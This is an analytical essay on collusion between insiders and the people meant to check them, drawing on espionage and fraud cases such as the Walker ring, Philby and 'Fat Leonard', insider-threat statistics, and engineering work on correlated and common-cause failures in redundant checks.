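The recruits also gave Walker back access that he had lost, which shows that removing one insider's access does not help much if an accomplice can get it. Retirement took away Walker's clearance and his reasons to be near a code room, but he had anticipated this and had Whitworth in place a year beforehand. The supply of keys from the *Niagara Falls* resumed when Whitworth took over the post. Later Walker urged Arthur to find work with a defence contractor, and as late as 1985 he was interested in getting Laura back into the military or into the CIA.

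People close to Walker knew about his spying for years without reporting it. His wife Barbara grew suspicious when the family's money problems disappeared, and within a year of his first sale she found a grocery bag full of classified documents. He admitted everything and took her along to one of his drops, apparently hoping to make her complicit. She threatened many times to report him but didn't do so until November 1984, about 16 years after finding the bag and long after their divorce. Laura had also known since at least 1979.

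Neither woman was a checker with a duty to review Walker's work, and it isn't clear whether either stayed quiet for his sake, for the family's or out of fear. Heath attributes Barbara's eventual report to drunken spite over "unpaid hush money", in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on Schneier's 2005 post. If Walker was paying Barbara to keep quiet, she was acting much like a bribed checker, and she stayed silent until around the time the payments stopped.

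### How the ring broke

KGB officers had worried about this. They told Walker from the start never to reveal anything to his wife or other relatives. When his Soviet contact met him in Casablanca in the summer of 1977, the contact denounced the recruitment of Whitworth, and Walker promised to bring in nobody else. He then recruited his brother and his son. The KGB also turned down his offer of more frequent deliveries, although Whitworth was producing plenty of material. Each additional member or delivery was another chance for something to go wrong, and the KGB already had a very good source.

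Whitworth was the first to waver. In late 1980 naval investigators came to his base in Alameda, California, about a rape case, and the visit frightened him. He later deliberately ruined a batch of film, hoping the KGB would pay for it twice. In May 1984 he began writing anonymously to the FBI in San Francisco under the name "RUS", offering to reveal secrets. He couldn't bring himself to go through with it. The FBI couldn't trace him, and connected the letters to Walker only after the ring had collapsed.

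Barbara's report nearly came to nothing as well. On November 29, 1984, an FBI agent from the Hyannis office in Massachusetts interviewed her. She described the trips to the drops near Washington, and the details matched KGB methods. But the agent noted that she seemed to have been drinking when she opened the door and drank a large glass of vodka while they talked. She was also evasive about why she had waited so long to report him. The agent decided that alcohol and resentment of her former husband could explain the story and marked it as needing no follow-up, and the Boston office filed it away.

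About a month later, a supervisor making a routine quarterly check of inactive files noticed the report and sent it to Norfolk, where the alleged spying had taken place. Of all the checks in the case, this one comes closest to what independent checking should do. The supervisor was reviewing another person's decision and hadn't spent an evening interviewing the witness. The report described KGB techniques, regardless of how much vodka she had drunk. Even so, the quarterly review might easily have missed the report, because nobody had flagged the file.

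The FBI's Norfolk office took up the case in February 1985. Laura confirmed parts of her mother's account and telephoned her father while the FBI recorded the call. The FBI then set up wiretaps. On May 20 agents watched Walker leave a bag of documents from Michael's ship, the *Nimitz*, at a roadside drop in Maryland, and arrested Walker at a motel. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 127 documents, while the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *Jerry Whitworth is a zero at the bone. He believes in nothing* (2015) gives 129.

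Navy investigators did little to uncover the ring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gave Federal Agencies Little Help in Breaking Big Espionage Cases*, though they later got a confession from Michael. KGB officers did not believe that Walker's former wife had turned him in. They suspected a traitor among the few colleagues who knew about Walker.

### Two people for every key

After the arrests, a commission led by Richard Stilwell, a retired general, examined the department's security. It reported in November 1985 with 63 recommendations, several of them about people who handle codes. Until 1975 the department had formally authorised everyone with access to code material and made them sign a statement about their responsibilities. It dropped the scheme, which covered hundreds of thousands of people and seemed to bring little benefit. The commission wanted a new version for the smaller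 group with continuing access to large amounts of code material, or to material with especially sensitive uses. These people would also have to agree to take a lie detector test if asked.

The commission also proposed that nobody work alone where top secret material was in use or in storage, unless a senior official granted a waiver. For copying classified papers, it offered a choice of controls, one of which was to have two people present. The department already required two witnesses to sign for the destruction of top secret papers, but the commission found that many parts of the department neither followed nor enforced this rule.

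Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave the recommendations what his spokesman called a "general endorsement" and ordered a one-time security inspection throughout the department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Dept., Adhering to Panel's Recommendation, Orders Security Inspection*. The Navy had already started to act, and from August 1985 it moved about half of its roughly 1,250 custodians of code material to other jobs before their tours were due to end, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reports. The Navy called this a precaution that reflected badly on nobody. Moving custodians would not prevent copying, but it would break up any undiscovered arrangement between a custodian and a colleague.

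Two-person integrity dealt with copying more directly. Dillon and colleagues write that the Navy Department introduced it after the Walker case came to light, to end single-person access to keys. They give no date for the change, which could have come at any time between May 1985 and March 1992. A retired Navy cryptologist who commented on Schneier's 2005 post remembered it as part of the aftermath of the arrest, which suggests a date early in that range.

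Besides the second person and the safe with two combination locks, the rule requires two locking devices and a physical barrier for the code machines, according to *Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text. Dillon and colleagues add that the rule applies from when a unit collects the material until the material is destroyed, and that it covers the people who use the keys as well as the custodians who store them. Old keys therefore get the same protection as new ones, which matters if Walker sold mostly old keys, as he claimed.

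The retired cryptologist called the rule a "scheduling nightmare" because his colleagues had to divide into two groups, one with the combination to the outer lock and one with the combination to the inner lock, and someone from each group always had to be available. Dillon and colleagues say that a ship could manage the arrangement fairly easily but that it was much harder for ground forces. The Navy's code authority granted waivers to tactical units.

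Walker's first sale was a key list that he copied at headquarters. Under the two-person rule, he would have needed a second person who was inattentive or willing to help. The same applies to the lists he took on the *Niagara Falls* and the ones Whitworth took after him. Walker would also have broken the rule by carrying keys alone to the officers' quarters, even before he photographed them. But both men also photographed ordinary classified messages, and Walker sold operational orders and war plans, none of which the rule covers.

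A second lock on the key safe would have made no difference to Arthur, who took ship repair and damage-control documents from a contractor. Michael worked in the *Nimitz*'s administration office and had no keys to sell. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that his part was "a random grabbing" of classified material, some of it useful for only hours or days. Investigators found about 15 pounds of papers in his sleeping area that should have been destroyed. Making sure someone properly witnessed the destruction would have been a better defence against him than a second lock.

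The two-person rule would thus have covered the most damaging thefts, which the two radio specialists carried out. Its effectiveness would have depended on how Walker responded. He took about four years to recruit Whitworth, and the Navy then kept posting them to different places, so he would have needed a new accomplice at nearly every station. But the rule would also have given him a reason to recruit the person working beside him, which he had never had before, and in 1970 the Navy had already posted him to the same station as Whitworth, who eventually agreed to help him.

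## Cases in which the checker took part, and how common they are

*Spotlight On* (King, 2012), a study of insiders involved in organised crime, describes a fraud that was simpler than the thefts in the Walker case but, unlike them, needed help from someone responsible for checking the thieves. An office that paid tax refunds required two employees to issue each cheque. Both employees belonged to the same criminal group, and they issued fraudulent cheques to its other members. The paperwork probably looked in order, because two employees had issued every cheque, as the rule required.

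King's cases come from the files of CERT, the insider-threat group at Carnegie Mellon University. In another, five junior employees of a credit-reporting company altered records for a car salesman, who paid $150 per record so that people with poor credit could buy cars. The salesman had befriended one employee, who recruited the others. The company had a procedure for verifying changes, but two of the five had the authority to override it. The fraud went on for more than a year before a routine audit found it.

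### Kim Philby and the Soviet defector

A counter-intelligence service checks the people who handle a country's secrets, looking for spies among them. Kim Philby defeated British counter-intelligence from inside. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, and he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in 1940. By the end of 1944 he ran its section responsible for counter-intelligence against the Soviet Union, so evidence about Soviet spies tended to reach him.

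In late summer 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer working as a vice-consul in Istanbul, offered to defect. He would name Soviet agents in Britain in return for money and asylum, and he said one of them ran a section of British counter-intelligence. MI6 gave the matter to Philby, who had good reason to think Volkov meant him. Philby warned Moscow, arranged to handle the case in Istanbul himself, and deliberately delayed the trip. By the time he arrived, Soviet officers had flown Volkov home.

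In the Volkov affair, Philby was both the checker and the person under suspicion, so the case was partly a failure to separate duties, as when Walker counted his own key lists. Philby's actions in 1951 were collusion in the full sense. MI6 had posted him to Washington to work with the CIA and the FBI, and there he learned that investigators were closing in on Donald Maclean, a British diplomat he knew to be a Soviet agent. Philby helped to get a warning to Maclean, who fled to the Soviet Union in May 1951 with Guy Burgess, another Soviet agent, who had been living in Philby's house.

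Philby lost his job because of his connection with Burgess, but he didn't confess, and the evidence was too weak to prosecute him. In 1955 the Foreign Secretary, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that he had no reason to conclude that Philby had betrayed his country. Former colleagues in MI6 had defended Philby throughout, and the service later used him again as a source in Beirut. In January 1963 one of those colleagues confronted him there with new evidence. Philby made a partial confession and escaped to Moscow.

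Philby's friends helped him for more than a decade out of loyalty, but they weren't colluding with him, because they believed he was innocent. He also didn't need an accomplice in his own office, because the British had let the section he headed decide alone what to do with an accusation against it.

### Clyde Conrad's colleagues

Conrad was a US Army sergeant who looked after classified documents, including plans for fighting a Soviet invasion, at the headquarters of the 8th Infantry Division in West Germany. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), a Defense Department study of 150 spies, names Conrad and six other members of his ring. One of them, Zoltan Szabo, had served in the same division and recruited Conrad to spy for Hungary in the 1970s. The Hungarians passed what they bought to the Soviet Union.

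The Army controlled the plans by relying on a few trusted custodians to store and account for them, and on the custodians' colleagues to notice if papers went missing. Conrad was a custodian, so he could defeat the first safeguard alone. To defeat the second, he had the help of Roderick Ramsay, who arrived in Germany in 1983 and worked in the same section. Ramsay supplied top secret NATO plans for the defence of Europe, along with details of where NATO kept its nuclear weapons. The Army did not know that Ramsay had robbed a bank in Vermont in the year he enlisted, and would hardly have chosen him to watch Conrad if it had.

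Like Walker, Conrad lost his access when he retired, and he paid serving soldiers to replace it. Kelly Warren, a clerk at the division, let him copy its plans for a counterattack. Ramsay recruited two more soldiers, Jeffrey Rondeau and Jeffrey Gregory.

Conrad's ring was closer than Walker's to collusion between a checker and the person being checked. Walker's recruits stole in different places, whereas several of Conrad's worked in one headquarters and had a duty to report what they saw each other doing. But most of them were checkers only in that weak sense, like the missile officers at Malmstrom who knew about the cheating. A rule that two people must handle each plan together would have done little good in that office, because the two could have been Conrad and Ramsay.

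An outside tip, not the unit's own controls, led investigators to the ring. István Belovai, a Hungarian intelligence officer, told the CIA that Western war plans were reaching Budapest, and investigators then spent years tracing the source. West German police arrested Conrad in August 1988. A German court gave him a life sentence in 1990, and he died in prison in 1998. American courts later sentenced Ramsay to 36 years and Warren to 25.

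### A Navy investigator and the contractor Leonard Francis

Leonard Francis, a Malaysian businessman, ran a company that serviced US Navy ships in Asian ports. He overbilled the Navy by at least $35 million, according to the Navy Times (2016), and bribed Navy officials with luxury hotel stays and prostitutes. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), the outside check on such frauds, opened several investigations into him.

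Francis bribed John Beliveau, an NCIS supervisory agent, with cash, travel and the services of prostitutes. While NCIS agents in Singapore filed reports on witnesses and wiretaps in an internal database, Beliveau passed the information to Francis from a desk nearby, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016). Government Executive's *Former NCIS Supervisor Gets Longest Sentence Yet in 'Fat Leonard' Bribery Case* (2016) reports that he searched the database between 2008 and 2012. Prosecutors said he shared hundreds of internal files, according to The Day's *Ex-federal agent sentenced to 12 years in Navy scandal*.

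Beliveau's conduct meets all the conditions for collusion. He knew that Francis was under investigation for fraud and hid what he knew from his colleagues to help Francis, in exchange for bribes. Beliveau's lawyer mentioned his client's depression, anxiety and drinking, and told the court that Francis had targeted him. His vulnerability may explain why Francis chose him, but taking bribes to help a suspect is still collusion.

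Francis had an easier task than a thief who needs two people to approve a payment, since either person can stop the payment by refusing. An investigation that many agents can read stays secret only if all of them keep it secret, so one corrupt agent was enough to warn Francis. Assigning more investigators would have helped to find evidence, but it would also have given Francis more people to bribe.

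Once investigators suspected a leak, they planted a false report in the database that the inquiry had closed. In September 2013 Francis felt safe enough as a result to travel to San Diego, where agents arrested him. Beliveau pleaded guilty that December, the Justice Department says, and in October 2016 a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison and ordered him to repay $20 million. By then prosecutors had charged 16 people in the wider case. Francis received a 15-year sentence in November 2024, after escaping from house arrest and spending more than a year in Venezuela.

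### The Marine guards in Moscow

In 1987 American officials thought they had found a much worse case. The previous December, Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the US embassy in Moscow, had admitted to contact with the KGB. It had approached him through his Soviet girlfriend. Naval investigators questioned other guards, and in March 1987 one guard, Corporal Arnold Bracy, signed a statement saying he and Lonetree had let Soviet agents into the embassy at night and dealt with the alarms.

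If the statement had been true, two men who were supposed to check each other would have opened the most sensitive rooms in the building together. But Bracy withdrew it almost immediately and said that the investigators had pressured him into signing. They found nothing to corroborate it, and in June the Marine Corps dropped the charges against him. In August a court-martial convicted Lonetree of espionage for giving the KGB information, but not for letting anyone into the embassy. He served about nine years. Herbig and Wiskoff's study includes him but doesn't list him among the pairs or groups, so he counts as a lone spy.

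The government had acted before it had the evidence. It replaced the whole guard detachment in Moscow, and the embassy stopped using its code machines and sent messages by courier. When Secretary of State George Shultz visited in April, he worked from a secure trailer because officials no longer trusted the embassy's rooms. Investigators interviewed hundreds of Marines.

Some of this was reasonable given what officials knew in March. When one guard is disloyal, the other's logs and memory help to establish what happened. If both are disloyal, neither guard's logs or memory can be trusted, and the embassy has to assume that everything behind the doors is compromised. A suspicion of collusion therefore calls for a far larger response than a suspicion about one person, even when the evidence for it is much weaker, and in this case the evidence was one disputed statement.

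The allegation kept Bracy in custody for months over something he very likely did not do, and it probably also helped a real spy. The CIA had been losing its Soviet agents since 1985 and did not know why, and disloyal guards seemed to offer an explanation. The main culprit was Aldrich Ames, a CIA counter-intelligence officer, whom the FBI did not arrest until 1994. Other errors contributed to that delay, but investigating the Marines took time that officials could have spent looking among their own colleagues.

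### How often insiders act together

Cases like these attract attention because they are dramatic, so they are weak evidence of how common collusion is. Several collections of cases provide better evidence, although each measures something slightly different.

Of Herbig and Wiskoff's 150 American spies, 86 acted alone, 39 worked in pairs and 25 belonged to groups of three or more, so 43% had at least one partner. But the partner was often not a colleague with access to the same secrets. Christopher Boyce worked for a defence contractor, while his partner Andrew Lee had no clearance. Ruby Schuler, a secretary at another contractor, let her lover James Harper into the office at night to copy documents from her employer's safe. Fifteen of the 39 people in pairs had partners who were foreigners or whom prosecutors never indicted. The share of spies helped by somebody assigned to check them must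 therefore be much smaller than 43%.

Friends and relatives have become more important as recruiters. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) extended the study to 209 people. Among those whom somebody else recruited, friends or family recruited 7 of the 33 who started before 1980 and 11 of the 27 who started from 1990 onwards. Foreign intelligence services recruited the rest of the later group. The numbers are small, but they suggest that Walker's habit of recruiting friends and relatives was not unusual.

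CERT's figures cover fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property and other misuse. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) counts 128 insiders, or 11.5% of the total, who colluded with at least one other insider. Another 171 colluded only with outsiders. The insider acted alone in 683 cases, and CERT could not tell in 123. Nearly all the cases come from American courts, most of them federal.

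The rate was lower still in finance. Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 67 insider frauds from US Secret Service files, mostly at banks and similar firms. Only 13 involved collusion, and only four of those involved a second insider. In the other nine, the partners were all outsiders, who typically bought stolen customer data or posed as account holders. The study reports a collusion rate of 16% because it divides the 13 cases by 80, a total that includes 13 frauds with no insider. Among the 67 insider frauds, the rate is 19%.

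Cummings and colleagues also found that only one of the collusion cases involved a manager. They concluded that managers did not need accomplices, and that the staff they did involve mostly didn't know they were helping with a fraud. In the terms used earlier, those employees were deceived checkers. The typical manager's fraud lasted 33 months, compared with 18 for other employees. A low rate of collusion can therefore indicate weak controls, because it may mean that one person with enough authority could bypass them alone.

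The highest rate comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) on 2,402 frauds from 143 countries and territories that its members investigated. One person acted alone in 51% of the cases, two people worked together in 18%, and three or more did so in 31%. Here too, many of the partners were suppliers or customers rather than fellow employees.

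| Collection | What it counts | Had any partner | Had another insider as partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig and Wiskoff | 150 American spies, 1947–2001 | 43% | No separate figure |
| Software Engineering Institute | About 1,100 malicious insiders, United States | 27% | 11.5% |
| Cummings and colleagues | 67 insider frauds, mostly in US finance | 19% | 6% |
| ACFE | 2,402 workplace frauds worldwide | 49% | No separate figure |

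Part of the gap between ACFE and CERT is probably due to the kinds of fraud they include. Corruption features in 45% of ACFE's cases, and bribery requires at least two people. Geography also matters, since CERT's data are American and ACFE found collusion least common in Western Europe and in the United States and Canada.

None of these percentages is the chance that a given checker will collude. Suppose 1,000 offices each require two clerks to approve every payment. In three offices the clerks steal together, and nobody in any office manages to steal alone. Collusion then accounts for every theft, although only three of the 1,000 pairs collude. Without the rule, there would probably be more thefts, most of them by clerks working alone. The share of frauds that involve collusion therefore depends partly on how many thieves the controls force to find a partner.

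### Undetected cases

All four collections contain only cases that somebody discovered. This distorts the percentages unless investigators are equally likely to catch lone offenders and groups, and there is no reason to expect that. Suppose employees commit 100 thefts alone and another 100 with a checker. If investigators find 50 of the lone thefts and 20 of the collusive ones, collusion will appear in 29% of known cases, although its true share is half.

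A checker who stays silent removes the most likely source of discovery, which suggests that collusion is more common among all cases than among the known ones. But each extra member is another person who might give the group away, as Walker's KGB handlers feared. Tips revealed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and over half of the tips came from employees. If groups leak more than lone offenders do, collusion is less common overall than among the known cases.

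The spy data partly support the first possibility. The authorities caught 31% of lone spies before they had passed on any information, compared with 20% of those in groups. Of the spies who did pass something on, 45% of group members lasted five years or more, compared with 27% of lone spies. If groups take longer to catch, more of them will still be at work at any given time and missing from the data.

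This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the 25 group members belonged to only eight groups, and 11 of them came from the Conrad and Walker rings. When a ring survives long enough, several of its members can count as long-lasting spies, although they all benefited from the same luck or skill. Spies in pairs were also slightly less likely than lone spies to last five years. Herbig and Wiskoff warn that they could use only public sources, and that nobody knows how many other spies remain classified, unprosecuted or undiscovered.

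### Whether partners cause larger losses

The median loss in ACFE's data rises with the number of perpetrators, from $55,000 for one to $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests this is partly because people working together are better at getting round controls. That is plausible, and it is what we would expect where controls rely on the separation of duties.

The cause could also run the other way, with the chance to steal a large sum leading an employee to take on partners. A $5,000 fraud isn't worth sharing, while one worth several million dollars can pay for a whole group and may need that many people to carry it out. Investigators probably also look harder for accomplices when more money is missing, so some small frauds recorded as the work of one person may have involved two.

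Differences between the schemes further complicate the comparison. More than half of the corruption and financial statement frauds in ACFE's study involved several people, and these kinds of fraud tend to cause larger losses. The median loss was $1 million for falsified financial statements, compared with $100,000 for the theft or misuse of a company's assets. Seniority may also affect the comparison, because executives have more subordinates to involve and frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees.

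Losses in individual cases also vary widely around the medians. A quarter of the frauds by one person cost at least $250,000, and a quarter of those by three or more people cost $65,000 or less. A company that discovers a large loss therefore can't infer from its size that a checker took part.

In the largest fraud that King describes, an employee of a city tax office stole $48 million over almost 20 years by preparing refund cheques for companies that did not exist. She had helped to design the office's new computer system and had persuaded her managers to leave her department out of the system's auditing process. Her niece paid the cheques into the fake companies' accounts and shared out the money among the other members of the scheme. Her accomplices helped to handle the proceeds, but the exemption from auditing kept the thefts hidden, and the managers who granted it apparently suspected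 nothing.

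## How much a second checker adds when failures are linked

The value of a second checker depends on the chance that the second person fails when the first has already failed. Even a weak link between their failures can remove most of that value. Case files show how often the insiders who got caught had a partner, which is a different number.

### Two people who may both be disloyal

Suppose one employee in 1,000 is disloyal (p = 0.001). If each member of a pair is disloyal independently of the other, both are disloyal with probability p², or one in a million.

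The usual measure of a link between them is the correlation, r. It is 0 if one person's loyalty has nothing to do with the other's, and 1 if the two are always loyal or disloyal together. One way to picture values in between is to imagine that in a fraction r of pairs the second person simply takes after the first, while in the other pairs the second person is disloyal with the ordinary probability p. When the first person is disloyal, the second is then disloyal with probability r + (1 − r)p. Multiplying this by p, the chance that the first is disloyal, gives:

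probability that both are disloyal = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Even at r = 0.01, the chance that both people fail is about one in 91,000, 11 times the figure for independent people. At r = 0.1 it is about one in 9,900, roughly a hundred times the independent figure. At r = 1 it is one in 1,000, the same as for one person alone, so the second person adds nothing.

Such small correlations matter because disloyalty is rare. At r = 0.1, someone whose partner is disloyal has about a 10% chance of being disloyal too, compared with 0.1% for a randomly chosen employee.

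No organisation could learn r from its own records. Among 500 pairs of employees, we would expect 0.05 disloyal pairs at r = 0.1 and 0.0005 at r = 0, so the records would almost certainly show none in either case. Finding none is therefore very weak evidence that disloyalty is independent within pairs. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, where failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

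People can also deliberately raise the correlation. Walker did so by recruiting his friend and his relatives, and an outsider can do it by force. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a paper on nuclear security by Bunn and Sagan, describes a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped both managers' families, forced the managers to help, and took £26 million. The managers' personnel files could not have shown that the two would fail together, because there was no link until the thieves created it.

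### Why more checkers stop helping

Adding a third checker when two are not enough works well against mistakes the checkers make independently, but it does nothing about a flaw they all share.

Take a group of clerks who approve payments. With probability q, a bad payment is of a kind that none of them can recognise, perhaps because they all took the same course. Otherwise each clerk misses it independently with probability m. The chance that all n clerks miss it is:

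q + (1 − q)mⁿ

With q = 0.01 and m = 0.05, one clerk misses 5.95% of bad payments. A manager who measured that rate and assumed that clerks miss payments independently would multiply by 5.95% again for each extra clerk, and get the figures in the middle column.

| Clerks | All miss, assuming independence | All miss, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.01% |

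The second clerk is well worth having, but the third makes little difference. With three clerks, the true failure rate is about 48 times what the manager expects. As the number of clerks, n, grows, mⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total failure rate approaches q, so adding similar clerks can never bring it below 1%.

Past that point, money is better spent on reducing the shared flaw. If different training halved q to 0.5%, two clerks would together miss 0.75% of bad payments, a smaller share than a hundred clerks with the original training would miss. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* offers engineers a "redundancy–relevance boundary" for this kind of decision, which marks how many duplicate parts are worth having as shared failures become more prevalent.

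The floor also assumes that bad payments arrive at random. A thief who learns which bad payments the clerks cannot recognise will send only those, and all of them will get through.

### Choosing one's own checker

Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff, 10 of whom are spies. If the agency assigns reviewers at random, a spy's reviewer will be another spy about 0.9% of the time (9 in 999). If staff can pick their own reviewers and the spies know each other, every spy can choose another spy, which would make the check worthless for all 10 even though the staff and their clearances are the same.

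Even without a formal right to choose whom they work with, staff can swap shifts or ask to work with a friend. In 1984, two of her own bodyguards assassinated Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India. Sagan said in a recorded panel discussion, CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that the two had conspired to be put on the same detail and shot her when they were alone with her.

Researchers have tested random assignment as a remedy for collusion, but it gives less protection against a spy who can wait. If the agency draws a new reviewer every month, a spy has about a 42% chance of getting another spy at least once in five years. One such month is of little use to a spy who needs to pass many documents every month, but a spy who needs to steal a single file can follow the rules until it comes. Waiting is harder if the agency announces the reviewer only after the work is done.

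### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Researchers can run a million trials on computer programs, which they can't easily do with a pair of clerks. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested a method in which several people separately write a program for the same task, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Engineers proposed the method in 1978, but its cost mostly limited it to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again now that AI language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

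Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten to remove problems found in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

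The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Using programs from different universities did not prevent this, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of those, although it failed on only 936 cases in total. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about once in three million cases. Many other pairs never failed together.

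Some of the shared faults were the same mistake. Four students compared the cosines of angles rather than the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson add that many programs failed together because the same kind of input exposed faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code.

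Two clerks can tend to miss the same payments even if they have different training and have never met. Suppose 90% of bad payments are easy to spot and each clerk misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each clerk misses 41%. Each clerk then misses 5% overall. If their misses were independent across all bad payments, both clerks would miss the same payment 0.25% of the time. If their misses are independent only within the easy and hard groups, the figure is about 1.7%, because both clerks often miss the hard payments.

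Supporters of the method objected that better-managed programmers would have avoided most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this, and that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities had also found that failures were not independent. Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when most of its programs make the same error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has failed too. They are right about a missile interceptor, but the objection has more force for a checker, because two programs that give different wrong answers reveal that something is wrong. The count of 1,255 therefore probably overstates how often a comparison between programs would have missed an error.

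The experiment used short programs written for one problem by students, most of whom had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. More experience may not have helped much, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Duplication still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, and a group of three voting programs failed in 0.004%, about 17 times better. But three programs that failed independently at that average rate would have been nearly 500 times better. Researchers have since measured the same kind of overlap in the errors of AI models.

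### How engineers allow for common causes

Safety engineers have dealt with linked failures for decades. They use the term common-cause failure when one cause disables several parts meant to back each other up. In *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, a paper on risk models for nuclear plants, Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) look for a middle way between giving backup parts full credit and ignoring their benefit. Full credit makes a plant look safer than it is. If the benefit is ignored, the operator cannot tell which improvements are worth paying for.

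The simplest method assumes that a fixed share of each part's failures comes from common causes. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and 10% of these failures come from a cause that stops both pumps, then both fail about once in 9,900 attempts. This is almost the same as the result for two employees with r = 0.1.

The share should come from data. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory search failure reports from American nuclear plants for common-cause events and use those events to estimate the probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects analysts to group parts with the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because these are likely to fail from the same cause. A security manager could similarly group staff by who trained them, who recommended them and who their friends are. But there is no comparable database of pairs of disloyal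 employees, so any value of r for staff is mostly a guess.

Bäckström and colleagues also consider what to assume about the other pumps once one has failed. If the cause affects only the broken pump, the estimate for the others need not change. If the others may share the cause, the analyst raises their estimated probability of failure. The most cautious choice is to treat all of them as failed, much as American officials did with the Marine guards in Moscow, but this can be far too pessimistic.

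When one pump fails, the operator can test the others. If they start, the analyst can rule out a common cause and lower the risk estimate again. Investigating a suspect's colleagues is less conclusive, because a disloyal colleague will try to appear loyal.

### Sagan's case against more guards

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

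His first reason is that an extra part can cause a failure as well as prevent one. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his example of an aircraft in which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the numbers simple. With one engine, the aircraft crashes on 10 flights in 10,000. A second engine lowers this to eight, because the aircraft can usually survive losing one. A third raises it to 12, because it adds another engine that could destroy the others and almost no further protection.

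For guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider. If each guard has an independent 1% chance of being one, a force of n guards has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of including at least one insider, which is 4.9% for five guards and 18.2% for 20. A link between guards lowers these figures because insiders are concentrated in fewer forces, but it makes a force with one insider more likely to have another.

Whether extra people help depends on how many must be disloyal for the harm to occur. A false payment goes through only if every approver fails, whereas one corrupt investigator was enough to warn Leonard Francis. A guard force combines both cases, since one guard can open a gate but may not be able to defeat the rest of the force.

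Bunn and Sagan later cited a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This doesn't show that guards are less honest than other staff, because the figure doesn't account for how many guards there were or how much easier it was for them to steal. Bunn and Sagan also noted that one of Gandhi's assassins was a newly added guard. The other was her long-standing favourite, who might have killed her without help.

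Sagan's second reason is diffusion of responsibility, which he calls "social shirking". It doesn't affect machines, because an engine doesn't know it has a backup. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, agrees and gives the example of NASA's *Genesis* spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Even if 100 independent reviewers each had a 90% chance of missing the fault, the chance that all of them would miss it was only about 1 in 38,000. So the reviewers were almost certainly not 100 independent checks on those switches. Norman suspects shirking, but the reviewers may all have relied on the same drawings, or most of them may have been reviewing something else.

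The third reason is that people who believe they have a backup become overconfident and take more risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after a launch in unusually cold weather. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked, but the cold had stiffened both. On the night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the booster wanted to wait, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal.

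Others explain the decision differently. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's rules and engineering culture had made such risks seem normal. Sagan's explanation may be incomplete, but the managers did rely on a backup that was vulnerable to the same cold as the primary part.

### Replies to Sagan

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to guards. An aircraft can keep flying on one engine, but one guard usually can't defend a whole site. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He also distinguished failures in which one part causes another to fail from failures in which something outside affects both. Walker's recruitment of Whitworth was the first kind, and the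 Northern Bank robbery was the second.

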